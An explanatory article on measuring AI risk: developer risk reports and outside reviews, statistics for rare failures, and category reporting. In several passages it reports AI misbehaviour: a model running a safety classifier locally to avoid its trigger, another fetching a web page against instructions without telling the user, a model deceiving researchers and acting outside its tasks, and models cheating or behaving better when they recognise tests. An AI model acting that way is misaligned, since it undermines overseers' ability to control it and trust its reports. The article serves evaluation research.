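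In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also "low", mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also believed that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

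The reason a model's risk is low determines how long that verdict will last. If the risk is low because the model is well aligned, a more capable model trained the same way might also be low-risk. If it is low because the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each new model weakens the argument. Anthropic already had a stronger model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not intend to release it, but the Risk Report covers its internal use.

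Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a reassuring result less informative. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods give a "low" verdict 95% of the time when the risk is low. After a "low" verdict, the reader's estimate should fall to about 3% if the methods give that verdict 10% of the time when the risk is high, but only to about 14% if they give it 60% of the time.

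The October review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are consistent, since an early warning should come before the danger. But a reader told only that the risk is low would not learn that the models may already have crossed the warning threshold.

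### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results on alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

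Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

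In an average over many tests, gains elsewhere could have hidden both results. The decision was also based on tests of the model's behavior, while tiers such as High and Critical are about what a model can do. A company that checked only its capability tiers might have released the model.

Even so, outsiders know only that the model was below the standard. The news accounts don't give scores or make clear whether the standard was a number, a comparison with the previous model or a judgement about both. Comparing a model with its predecessor prevents a developer from quietly accepting a decline, but the comparison has to allow for chance. If a new model is no different from the old one and a company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline, at least one will do so 64% of the time, and someone will have to decide which declines are real.

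### Numerical thresholds or expert judgement

Critics of these verdicts often want numerical thresholds, fixed before the test. Outsiders could check whether a model had crossed one, and the developer couldn't reinterpret it when a release was due. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He also expects companies to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks they should honour thresholds even when the result seems not to count, because commitments are meant to hold under pressure.

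The version of Anthropic's safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

The best argument for judgement is that different measurements of the same model can conflict. On a general index of capability, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. A threshold on the index would hardly distinguish Model 2. On the second test, only Model 2 would exceed a threshold of 60%, while Mythos Preview would exceed one of 52% but its successor would not. Anyone setting a threshold first has to decide which test to trust,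 and that is also a judgement.

Numbers can create false precision as well. AILuminate's thresholds are exact, but its grades depend on grader errors and on which small open models are available. Developers can also train towards a known test, improving the score more than the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

But judgement handles mixed evidence better only if the experts are willing to reach a conclusion the developer doesn't want, and the developer has a financial interest in the result. METR's reviews are therefore useful because, unlike a risk level alone, they show which claims persuaded an outside group and which did not.

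A developer could combine the two approaches by treating a threshold as crossed if either the test result or the experts indicated that it was. Expert judgement could then make the threshold stricter but never more lenient. Axios reports that OpenAI made a similarly cautious decision when it slowed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

The numerical part of such a rule should use the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the estimate. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1%. A model with five failures in 1,000 responses and a model with 50 in 10,000 both have an estimated rate of 0.5%. The 95% interval reaches about 1.2% for the first model, which would not pass, and about 0.7% for the second, which would. Developers would then have a reason to run larger tests, since a model could no longer get a good level just because its test was too small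 to rule out a higher failure rate.

A rule like this would produce more false alarms. Under it, Anthropic's July models would probably have counted as past the early warning threshold for automated research, even though both Anthropic and METR considered the catastrophic risk low. That mistake would have led to extra safeguards and perhaps some delay, which is much less serious than failing to notice that a dangerous model has crossed a threshold.

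## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

A test that finds no failures gives a measured failure rate of zero, but the true rate could be any value low enough for a test of that size to miss. For the most severe harms, even a very low rate matters once millions of people use a model. Developers therefore need to estimate how high the true rate could be, ideally before anyone gets hurt.

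### The rule of three

Suppose a model has a true failure rate p and a tester runs n independent tests. The chance that they all pass is (1 − p)^n, the same expression that appears in the k-attempt formula. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

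p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound, because a model with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time.

Model A passed all 100 bioweapons prompts, so its true failure rate on such prompts could be almost 3%.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
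| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The rule holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches a share Se of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × Se). Every bound in the table would roughly double with the GPT-5 grader that found 48% of the harmful responses in Microsoft's data.

### Rates from internal monitoring

Monitoring a model in use can reveal failures that few tests are large enough to find. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model or an earlier version of it tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during use inside the company. In one case, a classifier had wrongly blocked a code change, so the model ran the classifier locally to find out what triggered it and avoid the trigger. In another, the model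 used a command-line tool to fetch a web page despite a clear instruction not to, and didn't tell the user.

If the true rate were 0.01%, a random sample of 3,200 completions would contain no such attempt about 73% of the time. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 5 had about 3,200 sessions. The audit is more likely than a random sample to produce such an attempt because it is designed to draw out bad behaviour, but an ordinary benchmark of that size would probably produce none.

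Anthropic doesn't give the total number of completions, so it is hard to say how many incidents "fewer than 0.01%" represents. Ten million completions could include up to 1,000 attempts. The rate per task could also be much higher. If each completion is one step in a task and a typical task takes 200 steps, up to 2% of tasks could include an attempt. The monitored traffic also contains some test transcripts, and the monitor may miss attempts. Anthropic could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of attempts, completions and tasks.

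### How far a clean result can change a belief

An upper bound doesn't tell a customer how much more confident to be after a clean test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two possibilities. Either the model is risky, with a failure rate of p, or it is acceptable, with a lower rate of rp. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is risky by

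Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest change in belief that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. A benchmark reaches its ceiling for evidence of safety when no prompt produces a failure.

The next table starts from a 50% chance that the model is risky and assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as a risky one (r = 0.5). AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

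| Failure rate of a risky model | Chance of risky after 520 clean prompts | Chance of risky after 100,000 clean prompts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 6.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 43.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 49.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.001% | 49.9% | 37.8% |

An AdvBench run with no failures is good evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a 0.01% rate, because a model that fails 0.01% of the time would pass almost as often as one that never fails.

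How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing a risky model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. Release then makes sense only when the odds that the model is risky are 1 to 100 or lower. By Kaur's calculation, reaching those odds from even odds takes 915 prompts without a failure if a risky model fails 1% of the time, 9,204 if it fails 0.1% of the time and 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time. If a risky model fails on fewer than about one in 72,000 prompts, 100,000 independent prompts without a failure can't halve the odds. To support a "low" risk verdict for failures that rare, a developer needs another kind of evidence.

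Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a risky rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. Both results are evidence of safety in this case, because a risky model would fail about five times on average and an acceptable one two or three times. For rare harms, a single failure is evidence of risk, and it is much stronger evidence than a clean result. At a risky rate of 0.01%, a single failure carries about 26 times as much evidence.

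### What eight test suites can establish

Kaur then checked whether eight widely used test suites have enough prompts that a model with a given failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For a failure rate of 1%, this takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. For a rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995, and none of the suites is that large. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

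Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 0.5% failure rate and a 1% failure rate. A tester using AdvBench would detect that difference about 23% of the time.

The audit uses only the number of prompts and assumed failure rates, so it doesn't measure how well the prompts were written. It also overstates what the largest and smallest suites can detect, because neither measures how often a model writes harmful answers. The largest, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, is multiple choice, and the smallest consists of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that measure needless refusals.

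Many benchmarks are also worth less than their size suggests, because their prompts include variations on the same template. If prompts come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With groups of ten and a within-group correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. Repeated responses to one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. If each of the four prompts had between one and five harmful responses, readers can tell only that the failure rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

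Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than fixed prompts. Suppose a red team, meaning a group that tries to make the model fail, would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is risky fall ninefold. Matching that with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if risky models fail on 0.1% of prompts. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. These rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the team's success rate against risky models by testing it on a model known to be dangerous. A team that sends 100 messages, each building on the last, has completed one trial, not 100.

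Kaur's limits for benchmarks assume that each prompt gives an independent pass or fail. Several groups have tried to learn more from each prompt than whether it passed or failed.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, influenced this research early on. In 2024, its researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models would produce a particular word or word fragment in response to random prompts, when that output was too rare to find by ordinary sampling.

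Researchers can estimate the probability of a rare output by searching for prompts that trigger it, then correcting for the search's bias towards such prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs this search often finds no trigger, and the estimate falls to zero. Such errors can look harmless when researchers compare methods by squared error. If the true probability is one in 100,000, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only one in ten billion. The paper therefore proposes scoring rules designed for rare events.

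Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from prompts that all seem safe. They estimate the probability of a harmful response for each test prompt, even when it is tiny, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. If p(n) is the probability that only the most dangerous one in n prompts reaches, their forecast is

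−ln p(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c come from fitting a straight line to the ten prompts on suitable logarithmic scales. The formula rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the highest flood in a century.

The danger can grow quickly. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1 in 100 reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst 1 in 1,000 reach 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and the formula assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

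| Number of prompts | Probability of harm on the worst prompt |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures, but the same data predict that some prompts in a large deployment will regularly produce them.

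Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their versions without safety training. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the instructions. They could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without sampling responses.

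The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, had an average error of about 250-fold. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the worst ten prompts. Forecasts that are too low are the ones that could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

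A smaller experiment used repeated sampling to estimate how often Claude 3.5 Haiku gave useful instructions in any wording, and the average error was only about 1.5-fold. The ten worst prompts are still a weak basis for a forecast, since a different test set would contain a different ten. The researchers also never predicted more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but nobody has checked that.

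### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Forecasts like these need a failure probability for each prompt, and measuring one by brute force can take tens of thousands of responses. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They take responses from an unsafe version of the model, where failures are common, and correct for how much less likely the original model was to write each one:

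estimated probability = average of [h × P(original) / P(unsafe)]

Here h is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise, and each P is the probability that one version of the model gives to that exact response.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. Of 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful. If each harmful response is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate for the original model is then (250 / 5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. If the tester instead sampled 500 responses from the original model, they would see no failures 95% of the time.

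To make the unsafe version, the researchers record a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and calculate the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it writes makes it less likely to refuse. If they add too much, the unsafe version produces responses that the original would almost never write, so most samples get almost no weight and a few dominate the estimate. They limit this problem by blending the two versions' word probabilities, or by having the unsafe version write only the opening and the original write the rest. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

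On StrongREJECT, 1,000 responses per request generally gave the same estimates as 10,000 from the original model. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their experiments. The saving was largest for the rarest behaviour, so the method helps most with failures that ordinary tests are most likely to miss.

The smallest estimates are unproven, though. For one request, the method puts Phi-4's failure probability at five in a trillion, which no brute-force test could confirm. The researchers' comparison of the two methods also left out requests with no failures in 10,000 tries. An estimate can be far too low if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, because the sample may contain no examples of that failure.

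The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It samples responses from the original model, pauses partway through them, and uses more of the available compute to continue those that seem to be heading towards a failure. It chooses these based on the model's internal activity, so most outsiders can't use it either.

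Importance sampling can also select prompts instead of responses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) identifies the kinds of input a model tends to get wrong, samples mainly from those, and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. For error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, its estimates have a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Uniform sampling would need 10 million to 100 million inputs for the same precision. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

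Better estimates for single prompts also show that the chance of a harmful answer can change greatly with wording, so a tester learns little from one prompt. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw harmful answers. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%.

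They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, by putting the share of rewordings whose failure probability exceeded a given level into the k-attempt formula. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question probably appeared in both groups. Predicting results for new questions would be harder.

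### Moving towards severe behaviour in steps

Eshra and colleagues built RARETRAP for models that testers can access only by sending prompts. It estimates how often the severity of a response exceeds a chosen level, whereas CVaR averages the severity of the worst outcomes. To make this estimate, RARETRAP breaks one very rare event into several that are each fairly common.

In one experiment, the researchers estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in response to prompts from a fixed random process. They began with 1,000 prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 492 tokens. Starting from the prompts behind those responses, they made small random changes and kept a new prompt only if its response also reached 492 tokens. This gave them a second set of 1,000, in which the longest tenth reached 1,022 tokens. The next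 set's cut-off was 2,243. In the last set, 23.3% of the responses reached 6,000, so the estimated probability was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

or about one in 4,300. The whole procedure took 3,700 prompts, because each new set reused 100 from the one before. Testing 3,700 random prompts directly would have produced less than one such response on average.

In four comparisons with ordinary random sampling, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from random sampling. Those comparisons cover only events common enough for random sampling to measure, and Eshra and colleagues don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

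The researchers haven't tried the method on dangerous content, where it would be harder to apply. Response length rises gradually, so the procedure can use it to identify prompts that are getting closer to the target. If a model flatly refuses every request for weapon instructions, all the responses score zero, and the procedure can't pick out a worst tenth to build on. A tester would need a severity scale that distinguishes between refusals, for example by how much background information they contain.

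The probability also depends heavily on where the prompts come from. RARETRAP turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second, "surrogate" model. Changing the surrogate lowered the estimated chance of severe repetition in Qwen3.8-27B from 5.0% to 0.09%. Both estimates are valid because they describe different sets of prompts, but a developer has to keep the surrogate fixed when comparing models.

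### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead take their prompts from real use. They select random conversations that users had with an older model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response, and an AI grader checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once it is released, the researchers apply the same grader to its real conversations to check the forecast.

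They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

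The simulation did less well when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it beat this assumption on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better overall. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, where a developer most needs a forecast, beating the assumption on eight of them.

The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

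Simulating an agent is harder because its actions depend on files and services that may have changed, and an unreleased model shouldn't act on live systems. The researchers had another AI model make up the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and past tool outputs. They then showed a separate AI judge pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

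Outside researchers can try a version of this with public data. Estimates based on 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent data.

The method does not help with the rarest failures. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting the estimate afterwards. Suppose such a failure occurs only in conversations about viruses, which make up 0.1% of the total, and that it occurs in one in 10,000 of them. A simulation of 100,000 virus conversations would contain about ten failures, and multiplying their rate by 0.1% gives the correct overall rate of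 one in 10 million. But the developer would need records of 100 million conversations to find that many about viruses, and would already have to suspect that viruses were a risky subject.

### When the tested prompts differ from real ones

All these methods measure failures on a particular set of prompts, and even a perfect estimate for that set can be wrong for real use. If a model fails only on a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million test prompts but half of real ones, a large test may well find no failures even though the model fails often in use. Kaur uses this argument to show that a test that finds no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless the tester can say how the test prompts relate to real ones.

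Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 questions from real chatbot users. On a measure of similar wording, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real questions. The gap is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble the requests of real criminals, because no large public collection of those exists.

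Jones and colleagues assume that test and real prompts come from the same source, and warn that attackers may adapt to the model. Williams and colleagues come closest to real use, but they had to leave out temporary chats, business accounts, API use, conversations with attachments, and users who hadn't agreed to share their data. Someone planning a serious crime might well use the model in one of these ways. A more capable model may also attract new uses that don't appear in old conversations.

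A change in who uses a model can matter more than an error in the estimate. Suppose the model fails on 1% of malicious requests and on nothing else. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the overall failure rate is one in a million. If word spreads that the model is useful for crime and malicious requests grow to one in 100, the overall rate rises 100-fold with no change to the model. Publishing the failure rate on malicious requests and their estimated share separately would let others update the forecast.

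### Models that recognise a test

A test can also differ from real use because the model notices that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions seemed to give the tests away. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, but GPT-5.2 sometimes did. In its written reasoning, it mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. For replayed conversations, all the measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use, which is one of the best reasons to use replayed conversations as tests.

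There is growing evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In an experiment described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed the passages in which it reasoned about being tested, and decreased when they inserted such passages into other reasoning.

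The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, seem especially aware of tests. Both were released in November 2026 and are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A belief about being tested shaped a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

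An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how large the effect could be. The task let the model cheat by taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

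This result comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a reminder to behave well. But another result suggests the same thing. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the artificial traps in peralice's benchmark, but it exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, the rule of three gives too low a bound. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and never fails on those. Only the remaining tests provide any evidence, so the bound becomes

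3 / [(1 − a) × n]

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them, about 0.18% if it recognises 43%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. Running more tests of the same kind helps very little at 99%, and not at all if the model recognises every test.

Tests can also overestimate failure rates. The Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems had been told that they were in a simulation, and they might have been more careful if they had known the systems were real. So a developer can't correct every test result by the same factor, but it can run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and publish both failure rates. On peralice's task, Fable 5.2 cheats almost five times as often without the added sentence, so someone who saw only the 7% would underestimate that rate.

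## Reporting by category and by worst case

Besides averaging results from separate categories, a tester can publish a table of failure rates, report the worst category, test every model on a fixed set of especially severe prompts, or withhold the average until a model meets a minimum standard in each category. These methods make rare, severe failures easier to see, but they need more data than an average does. The worst of many results is also often due to chance.

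Breaking results down by group, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation, is older than chatbots. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

Reporting by category works only if the tester knows which groups to separate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the term "hidden stratification" in 2020 for groups that nobody has labelled. In one of their examples, a program that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays did well on patients who already had a chest drain, which treats the condition, and much worse on untreated patients. At about the same time, Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to maximise worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst. An ordinary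 classifier in their experiments identified 97% of birds correctly on average, but only 60% in its worst group.

### A table of category rates

To make a category table, the tester divides the number of failures in each category by the number of responses in that category and adds a confidence interval. Model B's failure rate is 11% for bioweapons (95% interval about 6% to 19%) and 1.0% for hate speech (0.7% to 1.4%). The bioweapons interval is wide, but even its lower end is far above B's rate in any other category.

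A category table based on too few prompts is weak evidence about any single model. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) used a tool from Aymara AI to test models in ten categories, with 25 prompts per category. One response changes a model's failure rate in a category by four percentage points, and a model that passed all 25 prompts could still have a true failure rate of 11%.

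The average safe rate across the 20 models was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but prompt difficulty might explain part of it. The misinformation prompts included polite questions about whether vaccines cause autism, which a model can pass by answering accurately. In three other areas, Contreras gave the prompt generator examples to imitate, and for sexual content he added detailed instructions to write challenging prompts. A model's worst category may therefore be the one with the hardest prompts. Comparing models within one category avoids this problem because the prompts are the same for every model.

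Gray Swan publishes a separate rate for each hazard. Its tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking | Results listed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

A buyer can see that the two OpenAI models do worst on biological misuse and Gemini 4 Neon on reward hacking. But the columns measure different things. The misuse rates are the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds, while the reward hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task. Most users never attempt a jailbreak, but anyone who uses agents gives them ordinary tasks, so reward hacking could cause more incidents than misuse even if its rate is lower.

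The last column matters too, because comparing the highest rate on each model's page means taking the highest of 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and of eight for Gemini 4 Neon, which gives Astra twice as many chances of a high rate.

### How chance inflates the worst category

The worst-category rate exposes B's bioweapons failures, but when there are many small categories, the highest measured rate is usually well above the true one.

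Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 1% in each of 20 categories, and a tester uses 100 prompts per category. Each category has a 92% chance of producing two failures or fewer. The chance that all 20 do is 0.92 to the power 20, or about 19%. In the other 81% of tests, at least one category has a measured failure rate of 3% or higher. The worst category's measured rate is typically 3%, although every category's true rate is 1%.

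The worst category's rate would typically be 2% in a test with five categories of 100 prompts each, and 1.6% in a test with 20 categories of 1,000 prompts each. These rates are therefore comparable only between tests with the same categories and the same number of prompts in each.

Chance can also hide a category that really is worse. If one of the 20 categories has a true failure rate of 3% and the others have a rate of 1%, the worse category will have the highest measured rate, with no ties, only about a third of the time.

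Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. Suppose the tester wants to flag categories with a true failure rate above 1%. For a single category, four failures in 100 would be enough, because a category at 1% produces four or more only 1.8% of the time. Across 20 such categories, the same rule raises at least one false alarm in 31% of tests. To keep that figure below 5%, the correction limits each category's false-alarm rate to 0.25%, so the tester flags a category after six failures instead of four.

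The correction makes real problems harder to find. A category with a true failure rate of 5% has a 74% chance of reaching four failures but only a 38% chance of reaching six. For severe harms, missing a real problem is usually much worse than raising a false alarm.

It is better to flag a category at four failures and then retest it on 1,000 new prompts. If every category has a true failure rate of 1%, the tester will flag about one category for every three models tested, so retesting adds fewer than 400 prompts per model on average. The second result is also fairer, because the tester didn't select it for being high.

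### Partial pooling

Partial pooling reduces the noise in small categories by moving each category's rate towards the average. The noisier the rate, the further it moves. A common formula is

estimate = (x + Km) / (n + K)

where x is the number of failures in the category, n is the number of responses and m is the average failure rate. K sets the strength of the pooling. It works as if the tester had seen K extra responses that failed at the average rate.

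With m = 1% and K = 300, a category with three failures in 100 gets an estimate of (3 + 3) / 400, or 1.5%. A category with no failures gets 0.75%, which is more believable than zero. In the example with 20 identical categories, both estimates are closer to the true 1% than the raw rates of 3% and 0%.

The same settings would seriously distort B's results by reducing its bioweapons rate from 11% to 3.5%. The tester should therefore estimate K from how much the categories differ. If they differ no more than chance would predict, K should be large. B's five rates differ a great deal, and K = 16 roughly matches their spread. With that K and B's average category rate of 2.9%, the bioweapons estimate is 9.9%, close to the raw 11%.

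Even with a well-chosen K, pooling assumes that the tester had no prior reason to expect one category to differ from the rest. That may be reasonable for 20 kinds of fraud, but not for fraud and bioweapons. Pooled estimates are useful for ranking similar categories, but testers should also publish the raw counts for the most severe categories.

### More tests for severe categories

A tester with a fixed budget can also put more prompts where mistakes would matter most. If the aim is to estimate expected harm as precisely as possible, each category's number of prompts should be proportional to

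v × √[p(1 − p)]

where p is the expected failure rate and v is the category's share of real requests multiplied by the severity of a failure. Suppose hate speech makes up 40% of requests, with a severity of 1 and a failure rate of 1%. Bioweapons requests make up 1%, with a severity of 1,000 and a failure rate of 0.1%. Bioweapons should then get about eight times as many prompts as hate speech, even though requests about it are 40 times rarer.

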